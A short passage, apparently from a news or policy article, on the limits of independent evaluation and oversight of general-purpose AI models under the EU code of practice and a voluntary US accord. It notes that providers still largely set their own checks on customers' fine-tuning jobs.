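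Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in their January paper. In the United States, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

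None of these measures requires a provider to inspect a particular customer's training file, test the resulting model or report how often its checks fail. Providers still largely decide which checks to run on individual fine-tuning jobs and what thresholds to use.
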